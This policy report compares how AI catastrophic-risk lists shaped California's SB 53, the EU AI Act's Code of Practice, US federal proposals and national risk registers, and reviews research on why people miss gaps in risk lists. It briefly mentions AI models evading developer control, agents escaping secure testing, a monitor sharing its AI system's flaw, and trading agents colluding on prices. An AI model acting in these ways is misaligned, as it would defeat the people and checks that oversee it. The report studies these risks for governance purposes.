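Newsom had asked three people to lead a study: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. The group read the governor's request as covering only the most capable models, so before weighing any evidence it had excluded AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse.

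They relied on the *International AI Safety Report* for the risks themselves and, like the report, grouped them by strength of evidence. The evidence is well established for scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and loss of privacy. It is unclear but growing for large effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control.

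The harms in California's eventual law on catastrophic risk came from the group with the weaker evidence. This is understandable, because a harm that has already happened thousands of times, one victim at a time, is rarely the kind of disaster such a law is meant to prevent.

The working group also had to decide what counts as evidence. Newsom had demanded "empirical evidence and science", and if that meant only harm already observed, the list could not have included any unprecedented catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues argue for a broader standard that includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and comparisons with other industries such as tobacco and oil. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The principle is right, but AI risks are harder to predict this way because physicists understand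 nuclear weapons very well, while nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model would escape control.

They recommend asking about *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what earlier technology such as search engines created. SB 1047 similarly excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Between March and June the group strengthened its passages on CBRN weapons and loss of control. Much of the evidence on weapons came from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Companies test for weapons, hacking and autonomy, so evidence accumulates in those domains. Their safety policies have no equivalent test for damage to courts or the labour market. A group that relies on the available evidence will therefore tend to focus on the domains companies have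 chosen to test.

### Where the international list comes from

At a summit in Britain in 2023, governments agreed to commission the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the edition that California used was the work of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts had the final say over the content and made no policy recommendations. They covered only general-purpose AI, and chose the risks by reviewing published research and using their judgement, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

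The list changed between editions. In 2025, its section on systemic risks covered work, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, market concentration, single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. In 2026, the experts narrowed the report to risks emerging from the most capable AI, and that section covered only work and human autonomy. "Single points of failure" was the entry closest to a bank run caused by a fault in software that many banks share. A legislature that copied its headings from the 2026 edition would omit that entry, even though the danger remained.

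California's working group says which categories it borrowed from the report. The report's influence elsewhere is harder to establish. Many governments received it at summits and later paid for tests of biological and cyber risks, but they had nominated some of the experts and were worried about those risks before they received it.

The two groups also shared people. Rishi Bommasani, joint lead writer of the California report, also co-wrote the international report, as did two of his colleagues on the working group, Percy Liang and Deborah Raji. Bengio reviewed the draft of the California report. Where the two reports agree about which risks matter, their agreement should therefore count as closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

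### What SB 53 kept

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again with SB 53. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the working group had finished. In July, Wiener amended the bill to incorporate the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table traces each harm or domain from one list to the next.

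| Harm or domain | SB 1047, August 2024 | Newsom's veto message, September 2024 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Included | Not named | Growing evidence | Stayed |
| Critical infrastructure | Included, for cyberattacks | A "current" risk | Growing evidence on hacking | Covers cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight; does not name infrastructure |
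| AI acting beyond human control | Included, if the act would be a crime | Not named | Growing evidence | Stayed, with evading control as a separate entry |
| Elections and public debate | Absent | A "current" risk | Mentioned as misuse, but in neither evidence group | Absent |
| Work | Absent | A "current" risk | Growing evidence, but out of scope | Absent |
| Environment | Absent | Not named | Mentioned, but data centres out of scope | Absent |
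| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not named | No direct equivalent | Dropped |

The best evidence of the working group's influence is in *SB 53* (2025), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' official summary of the bill for legislators. It includes a letter in which the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies call the working group's report the foundation of SB 53. They match the bill's provisions to four recommendations in the report: published safety plans, published results of pre-release tests, reports of dangerous incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

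The letter is good evidence that the sponsors used the report to argue for the bill, but weaker evidence that they got their ideas from it. SB 1047 had already required published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's bigger change was to drop provisions such as compulsory audits, a shutdown mechanism, a new state board and the ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel". The cuts fit the working group's emphasis on transparency, but a senator who wanted to avoid another veto would have made many of them anyway.

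Bommasani and colleagues listed "large-scale labor market impacts" first among the risks with growing evidence. When the sponsors of SB 53 quoted that sentence, they replaced the phrase with an ellipsis and continued with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which they described as the risks the bill aimed to address. Wiener's own statement names the same three. The omission was not dishonest, because the working group had said it would not cover employment. But a legislator who read only the sponsors' summary would not have learned that the experts put mass disruption of employment in the same class as biological attacks.

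The law also departs from the working group's advice about which developers to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on computing power alone and considered company-size thresholds generally undesirable. SB 53 uses both, and its fullest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Newsom's complaint that small models might be just as dangerous applies to SB 53 too. He still signed it, which suggests that the lighter burden mattered more to him than the complaint.

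The final bill only partly adopted another recommendation. The working group wanted officials to be able to revise thresholds as AI changed. The sponsors' letter describes a version in which the attorney general could update one of the bill's main definitions. In the final version, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year from 2027 and recommends changes, but legislators must vote to add a missing domain to the law.

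The report by Bommasani and colleagues left a fainter trace in Newsom's signing statement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the statement as praising "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", while the report had hoped for a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Whoever drafted the statement had probably read the report, but the similar wording doesn't show why Newsom signed.

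California's process did not compare each AI risk with the state's existing powers. In 2023 Newsom ordered state agencies to check what they could already do about AI under existing law and to recommend updates. Bommasani and colleagues endorse such reviews as a way to find gaps, but they did not make the risk-by-risk comparison themselves. SB 53 therefore fills a gap in what the public knows about AI companies, and leaves open whether California's utility or hospital regulators have the powers they need.

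### Laws that order an assessment

Legislators sometimes pass a law mainly to gather information, as the US Congress did in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The version that came out of committee, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), called for a comprehensive list of potential threats, however unlikely, and recommendations for legislation. Its six examples were pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "emerging technologies". The enacted text, in the U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* (2022), has homeland security and disaster officials coordinate the work with other departments.

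Those officials turned to RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards that match the six examples almost exactly, so in practice the examples became the list. The only real change, explained in a footnote, was to replace "emerging technologies" with AI and move synthetic biology under pandemics. The think tank AEI nevertheless told its readers that Congress had requested AI as one of the six areas, when officials and researchers had made that choice. The choice was probably sensible, but it left other emerging technologies without a chapter.

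Willis and colleagues found that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, destabilise government, the economy and infrastructure, and perhaps leave humanity without power over its future. They found little evidence about how likely any of this is. They recommend more research on poorly understood risks, and detailed plans only where the evidence is adequate. In a table of possible precautions, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because its pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

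This is hard to accept for infrastructure, because a city without electricity needs much the same help whatever caused the failure. The Senate committee's version avoided this problem by instructing emergency planners to assume that transport, communications, energy, health care, water and finance might all be down.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill in September 2025 to get evidence from the AI systems themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the Energy Department would test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill's list of incidents is broader than California's and includes the erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour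 markets. The department could test whether a model will hack into a network, but it is not obvious how it would test for the erosion of civil liberties in a laboratory. The bill could easily list domains that are hard to measure and produce very few results about them.

Hawley says the administration already does some of this testing informally and that he would like "a little more process around it". His bill had not passed by September 2026, but Congress ordered a narrower assessment in its December 2025 defence act. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the act requires the Secretary of War to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models.

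### National risk registers

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment, and it leaves out some details that could help an attacker. Government departments propose risks, and officials and outside experts write a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each one, meant to be the worst version that is still plausible. They estimate the scenario's likelihood over the next two years if it would be deliberate, and over the next five years otherwise, then score its impact on people, the economy, essential services, the environment and security.

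The method suits sudden events. The 2023 edition described AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time and makes other emergencies worse, so it did not give AI its own scenario. Officials can plan for a national power outage in some detail, but gradual disempowerment has no single worst moment to describe, and nobody in an emergency planning office would be the obvious person to write it up.

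Parliament has examined the register's method as well as using its results. In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the classified assessment behind the register for looking only two years ahead and giving too little weight to unlikely but extreme events. The government later extended the period to five years for accidents and natural disasters, though the committee was only partly responsible, since other reviewers had also pressed for changes. Such scrutiny is a useful job for legislators because they can question how officials built a list without being experts on every entry.

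### Congress in 2026

Members of Congress had many AI bills in 2026 but disagreed about which dangers they were legislating against, and about whether AI posed any. Roll Call reports that in September, Speaker Mike Johnson called warnings about AI wiping out humanity overstated, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a possible session to amend and vote on AI bills, but wasn't sure the parties would agree.

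Some members of Congress now want a permanent body to investigate AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint House-Senate committee on AI safety, and that three representatives are starting a House caucus on the subject. A caucus can invite speakers and circulate drafts but cannot compel anyone to testify. A joint committee could have much more power, depending on how Congress set it up.

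Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Its members built up expertise and could draft laws as well as investigate. Critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI could work through a whole inventory instead of leaving electricity to one committee and banking to another, but very few people would then choose the domains.

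### A common starting point, or somebody's agenda?

Starting from an expert list is useful because it gives opponents a shared set of risks to work from. Li had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm California's AI industry, while Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step", as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, Li had co-led a report that took its list of risks from a report Bengio had chaired. After that, people in California argued less about whether catastrophic risk was real and more about what companies should disclose. The list doesn't fully explain this change, because SB 53 also required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

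A published list also makes omissions easier to challenge. Anyone can compare the working group's categories with SB 53 and ask why employment was left out. If Wiener had announced three dangers without such a list, readers would have had nothing to compare them with.

The opposite worry is that whoever writes the list decides what the law covers. Newsweek quotes Representative Thomas Massie as saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. California's experience only partly supports him. The state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 to the end. AI companies still influenced the list, though less directly, because the experts had little to go on besides what the companies had chosen to test for.

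The worry is more convincing about the risks that get left out than about those that get included. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would probably be on any serious list, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey rated all three as major risks. The same survey put concentrated power close to the top, but it does not appear in SB 53. Each group started from a list, or set itself a scope, that did not include it, and nobody voted to remove it.

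Committees could guard against this with little effort by publishing what they decided not to examine and naming someone who will examine it. Bommasani and colleagues stated that they were leaving out the topics of work and data centres, and called these opportunities for others, but they did not name anyone to take them up.

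## Which domains have laws and bills written down, and which have they left out?

Laws about catastrophic AI risk mostly list things an AI model might do, such as helping someone make a weapon, and seldom list the parts of society that would be harmed. Nearly all of them include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they hardly mention electricity, banking, courts or jobs. The form of the list largely determines whether a law covers other risks. A *closed list* covers only the risks it names, while an *open list* also covers unnamed risks that meet a stated test.

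### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, has an open-ended definition of systemic risk. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, the risk must come from the models' "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model's maker to the firms and people who use products built on the model.

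Those five protected interests come closest to a list of domains in European or American law on advanced AI, but they are so broad that it is hard to think of a disaster outside them. An explanatory passage in the Act gives narrower examples, including disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The Act sets no number of deaths or amount of money. To decide which models to cover, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure.

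No company can test a model for harm to "society as a whole", so the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, turns the definition into a procedure. Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN**: the model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
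- **Cyber-offence**: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also list other risks their models might pose to the five interests. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code's examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. Each company must consider serious incidents, near misses, similar models and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then studies the nature and source of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. For those and the four named risks, it writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger. If the risk is unacceptable under criteria the company itself has set and justified, the company adds safeguards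 and starts again.

The Code's suggested ways of gathering evidence, such as literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts, are much the same as those researchers use to build inventories. In effect, the Code requires each signatory to build an inventory for its own model.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026.

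### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a closed list. Harm above its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion counts as catastrophic only if a model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
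3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list limits which kinds of model conduct count, but not the domains in which the harm occurs. If a model evades control and more than 50 people die, it doesn't matter whether the cause was a poisoned water supply or a hospital that lost its records. Conduct outside the list isn't covered in any domain. The named crimes don't include arson, bribery or election fraud, whereas the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered serious crimes in general.

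The law also excludes information that people can find in similar form without an AI model, and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property, so the law leaves out most of the cost of a stock market crash.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so the act adds a second regulator but no new domain. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

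### China

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers a much wider range of risks. Its second version, published in September 2025, deals with flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and knock-on effects on society and the environment. Its entries include loss of control, knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, disruption of employment, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It grades risks by seriousness and sets no death-toll threshold. The framework is guidance that creates no legal duties by itself. A statute with the same contents would have been much harder to pass, because legislators would have had to decide who would pay for each entry and how courts would apply it.

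### The proposals in Washington

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court.

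A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody had thought of when the law passed, because a court can apply "reasonable" to them. But it was unclear what would count as reasonable, and the senators seem to have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted tests for cyberattacks as well, Rozen reported. Nobody had published a text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

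Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for catastrophic risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It describes these risks as "including" AI-enabled cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of human control, automated self-improvement, and agents that escape secure testing, so the standards could cover others too. Covered models would need an independent audit before they could go on sale.

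Infrastructure and work appear elsewhere in the framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the government would help states and cities defend "critical infrastructure and essential services" against AI-powered attacks and would fund worker training. The plan therefore aims to soften job losses, and it addresses them separately from catastrophe. The framework has no legislative text and could become several bills.

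The third proposal is the bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. It uses California's thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That condition suits a model about to help somebody release a virus, but it would be nearly useless against a slow loss of political control, which might never be imminent.

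| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it names | Threshold | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | "Significant impact"; no figures | Open |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | CBRN, loss of control, cyber-offence, harmful manipulation | Set by each company | Four fixed risks plus an open search |
| California's SB 53 | In force | CBRN help; unsupervised cyberattacks and some crimes; evading control | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Closed |
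| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Same as California | Closed |
| China's framework | Guidance | Technical flaws, many kinds of misuse, effects on society | No figures | Broad, but not binding |
| Senate duty of care | Talks stalled in September | "Catastrophic risks" | Not settled | Depends on the text |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles only | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, self-improvement, escaping agents | No figures | Open |
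| Anthropic's bill | Leaked draft, under revision | Catastrophic risk from AI models | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Fixed by numbers |

A federal list could also determine which state laws survive. The Senate negotiators wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. If Congress overrode state laws on every catastrophic risk but gave companies duties only about biological and nuclear weapons, California's coverage of loss of control would end and no federal duty would replace it. When comparing federal bills, it therefore matters whether each one overrides state laws on more risks than its own duties cover.

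### Closed lists and open lists

California's law is specific enough that a company's engineers can work out what to test for, such as whether a model helps with weapons. The company's lawyers can tell when it has done enough, and a prosecutor knows what to prove. Precision also helps a law survive a challenge, because American courts can strike down penalties if a law is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

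Another reason for closed lists is political, since a government could use broader powers to silence its critics. Harmful manipulation is the most delicate of the EU's four risks in this respect, because the line between manipulating voters and persuading them is partly a matter of opinion. American legislators also have to consider constitutional protection for speech, which may help explain why none of their proposals names harmful manipulation.

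A closed list is weak because its drafters have to guess what AI will be able to do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography. If a method for exploiting such weaknesses leaked and criminals used it to forge software updates for hospitals, many people could die. California's law might well not apply, because people would have carried out the attack and the model would have helped them by doing mathematics under supervision. The EU's cyber-offence entry would probably apply, because it covers a model that *enables* an attack. A closed list can therefore cover some unforeseen capabilities if its entries are broad, and California could close this gap by changing a few words.

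However its entries are worded, a law can cover a completely new kind of danger only if it includes an open-ended test or lets an official add entries. Cantwell's framework would have NIST update its standards regularly, whereas in California only legislators can add an entry.

Open lists also have a serious weakness, because somebody has to think of each risk. Under the EU's Code, that is mainly the company selling the model, which has a good reason to find as few risks as possible. The AI Office can see the company's safety framework, but if a risk is missing, the Office would have to show that the company should have identified it, which is much harder than showing that it skipped one of the four compulsory assessments. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, says providers are "expected" to identify the further risks, and companies will probably put less effort into those than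 into the four.

The Code's combination of four named risks and a search for others still seems better than either alone. Companies can't argue their way out of the four, and the search can, at least in principle, find risks beyond them.

### A test: the overloaded ambulance service

None of these laws and bills names the harm that would result if chatbots advised millions of worried people to call an ambulance during a health scare and, over several days, thousands of people with heart attacks and strokes died waiting.

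In California, the deaths would far exceed the threshold, though a lawyer could dispute whether several days of calls are a "single incident". Either way, the chatbots did none of the three things on the list. They gave no help with weapons, committed no crime and obeyed their developers. SB 53 would therefore not have required the company to consider the danger beforehand, and would not require the company to report it as a safety incident afterwards. The same is true in New York.

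Adding an entry would be awkward, because it is hard to justify penalizing a company when its chatbot gives sensible advice to too many people at once. A company that responded by making its chatbot discourage emergency calls might also cause more deaths than it prevented. Supporters of closed lists could fairly say that this problem is for the ambulance service to solve.

Under the EU's definition, the harm has a good chance of qualifying. It affects public health, it results from the models' reach, and it is foreseeable once someone has pointed it out. The Code also calls for companies to consider how fast people are adopting their models. But a company could reasonably argue that the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since a much weaker chatbot or a careless radio announcement could cause the same rush. It could also argue that the risk doesn't stem from its own model, because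 several companies' chatbots were giving the same advice. Under the Code, signatories should resolve such doubts by interpreting the list of risks in good faith, in light of how likely and severe the harm is.

The company probably wouldn't think of this risk unprompted. But if the AI Office or its scientific panel published a warning about it, signatories would have to take it into account when they next compiled their lists. In California, the same warning would create no duty until legislators changed the law. This is the main practical advantage of the open list, but it depends on officials looking for such risks.

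The American proposals would handle the case differently. Under Cantwell's framework, NIST would first have to write a standard for it. Under a duty of care, a judge might have to decide after the deaths whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen them.

### What a thousand documents cover

These few texts all cover only the most capable models. To see what AI governance covers more generally, researchers at MIT and CSET compared the AGORA archive with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. AGORA is a large collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI.

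According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents by the risks, industries and organisations they covered. An April 2026 update, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, extended this to more than 1,000 documents and added details such as whether each one had become law.

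| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security holes in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, suggests that documents may favour subjects that are well established in policy debate or already have legal and technical tools. This is plausible. Governments have had privacy laws for decades, and officials can copy security requirements from one document into the next, but there is no standard clause for stopping AI from devaluing human effort.

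The most striking omission is power centralisation, which Saeri and colleagues' experts rated among the most severe risks but which is near the bottom here. Weapons and cyberattacks, which dominate the laws on advanced models, are in neither group of five. Most of the archive seems to be about ordinary AI in offices and public agencies, where privacy breaches are a more pressing concern than pandemics.

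The exact order is uncertain. The model tended to count a document as covering a risk when it merely contained governance language. Nearly every law contains such language, so "governance failure" may rank high largely because of this error. The model was also tested on only six documents before it classified a thousand. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the results, it was still running a proper validation study and using spot-checks to correct mistakes in the meantime.

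The archive consists mainly of English-language documents from the United States, most of them federal and many only proposals. Members of Congress introduce far more AI bills than they pass, and a count of documents gives a failed bill the same weight as the EU's AI Act. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what American politicians have wanted to write about than of what the law requires, even in the United States. Readers can partly correct for this by filtering for enacted documents only.

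The archive also leaves out any law that doesn't mention AI. Competition law, labour law and national constitutions all limit power, but none would raise the count for power centralisation. Low coverage in AGORA therefore doesn't mean that no laws apply to a subject.

### Do other laws fill the gaps?

Rozen reported that President Trump held in September that the government already has adequate legal powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He has a reasonable case for some domains.

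Finance is probably the best covered. Regulators can inspect banks, require them to hold more capital, and halt trading in a panic, whatever the cause. An EU law on banks' digital resilience also lets regulators supervise the technology companies banks depend on most. Electricity and water have regulators and security rules in most rich countries. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI used in the safety systems of such utilities, though not all of its rules for high-risk uses apply yet. Utility regulators can require companies to keep backups and practise running by hand, which would also help against AI-enabled attacks, but they mostly can't make an AI company change its model.

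Negligence and product liability law is the most open-ended list, since people can sue over almost any kind of injury. The EU has revised its product liability rules to include software, for products sold from 9 December 2026. In the United States, a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Fear of lawsuits might well make companies more careful about ordinary accidents. It is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because no company could pay for a million deaths, and shareholders lose nothing more once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company. Victims also have to show who harmed them, which would be very difficult if the harm was a gradual loss of reliable news.

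Many laws cover elections and employment, but they address smaller harms than the catastrophes advanced AI could cause in these domains. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. Many countries require employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but this requirement doesn't apply when a firm stops recruiting young people, because nobody is laid off.

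Existing law is weakest on concentrated power. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish a dominant company for abusing its position, but a company that becomes dominant by selling a better product has usually broken no law. Power could also concentrate in a government, where the AI laws have a deliberate gap. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A leader who wanted automated surveillance and obedient weapons would be buying them for those purposes, so constitutions, courts and elections would have to stop that leader without help from the AI laws.

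## What do inventories miss, and how could anyone tell?

Researchers can partly measure how much an inventory leaves out, for example by comparing lists that two teams made independently. But the available tests work much better for dangers that somebody has thought of than for ones that nobody has. Asking experts to read a list and point out the gaps doesn't work well, as three psychologists found in the 1970s with an experiment about cars.

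### The car that wouldn't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published the experiment in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They drew a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. It had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

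Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "other". The table shows how much of it they moved.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" among people who saw the full tree | What "other" should have risen to | What it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
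| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved only 16 percent. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even the mechanics mostly did not notice that the ignition was missing.

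In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. If the same is true of AI, an incomplete inventory could make people underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge where it comes from.

### Why people overlook the gaps

Slovic and colleagues attribute this to *availability*. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and a list makes its own entries easy to think of. There are at least two other possible explanations. The categories might be ambiguous, so someone who thinks of a corroded wire might put it under "battery" when the researchers would have put it under "ignition". Or people might trust the researchers not to have left out anything important.

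Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. Trust in the source explained none of the effect. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse.

Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), argue that these explanations are not enough. They think people start by giving every category on a list an equal share and then adjust too little, a bias they call *partition dependence*. An equal share is about 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four. "Other" could therefore have risen a little in the car experiment even if nobody noticed anything was missing. Fox and Clemen found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, but leading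 experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of an earlier study of partition dependence with 603 Americans. One question was about the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. Some wordings lead people to think of two outcomes (it will or it won't), and others of seven days. The wording affected most of the answers, though less than in the original study. They found no consistent evidence that it changed which bets people chose. Ding and Feldman didn't repeat the car experiment, so their results support the general idea but don't confirm the size of the mechanics' error.

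Partition dependence may also have affected the most detailed ranking of AI risks. In the 2026 expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, so an equal split would put 20 points on "catastrophic". For the five most severe risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 12.8 to 21.5 percent. They may have had good reasons for these answers, but people with no idea might have given similar ones. Researchers could check this by splitting one of the mild levels in two for half of the experts. This shouldn't change the chance of catastrophe, so if that half gave lower estimates, the answers depend partly on the scale.

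### What experts tend to leave out

Slovic and colleagues also list six things that experts often overlook or misjudge when they analyse technical risks. The list is more than 45 years old and isn't about AI, so it can't have been copied from AI inventories and is a useful check on them. The last column of the table gives a possible AI equivalent of each item.

| What experts overlook | Example | Possible AI equivalent |
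|---|---|---|
| Human error | Poorly trained operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Officials approve AI decisions that they no longer understand |
| Limits of current science | People used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | A developer releases a model with an ability that nobody knew to test for |
| How a system works as a whole | Designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | AI agents that are safe one at a time cause a blackout together |
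| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems | People gradually lose their influence over the economy |
| Reactions to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains | Staff stop checking an AI system because a second one monitors it |
| Failures that hit every backup | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their cables ran close together | An AI system and its monitor run on the same model and have the same flaw |

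Human error and slow harm are fairly easy to add to an inventory once somebody remembers them. The DC-10's problem is harder to list, because an inventory could have had entries for both the cargo hold and the controls without anyone noticing the connection between them.

### Harms between domains

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for dangers of this kind. They study *emergent* risks, which arise when AI agents interact and which nobody could deduce from the behaviour of a single agent. Their main example is an electricity network in which AI agents trade power. They describe four patterns that could emerge: agents all buy or sell together, agents keep prices high without agreeing to, prices become chaotic, and agents develop their own ways of communicating.

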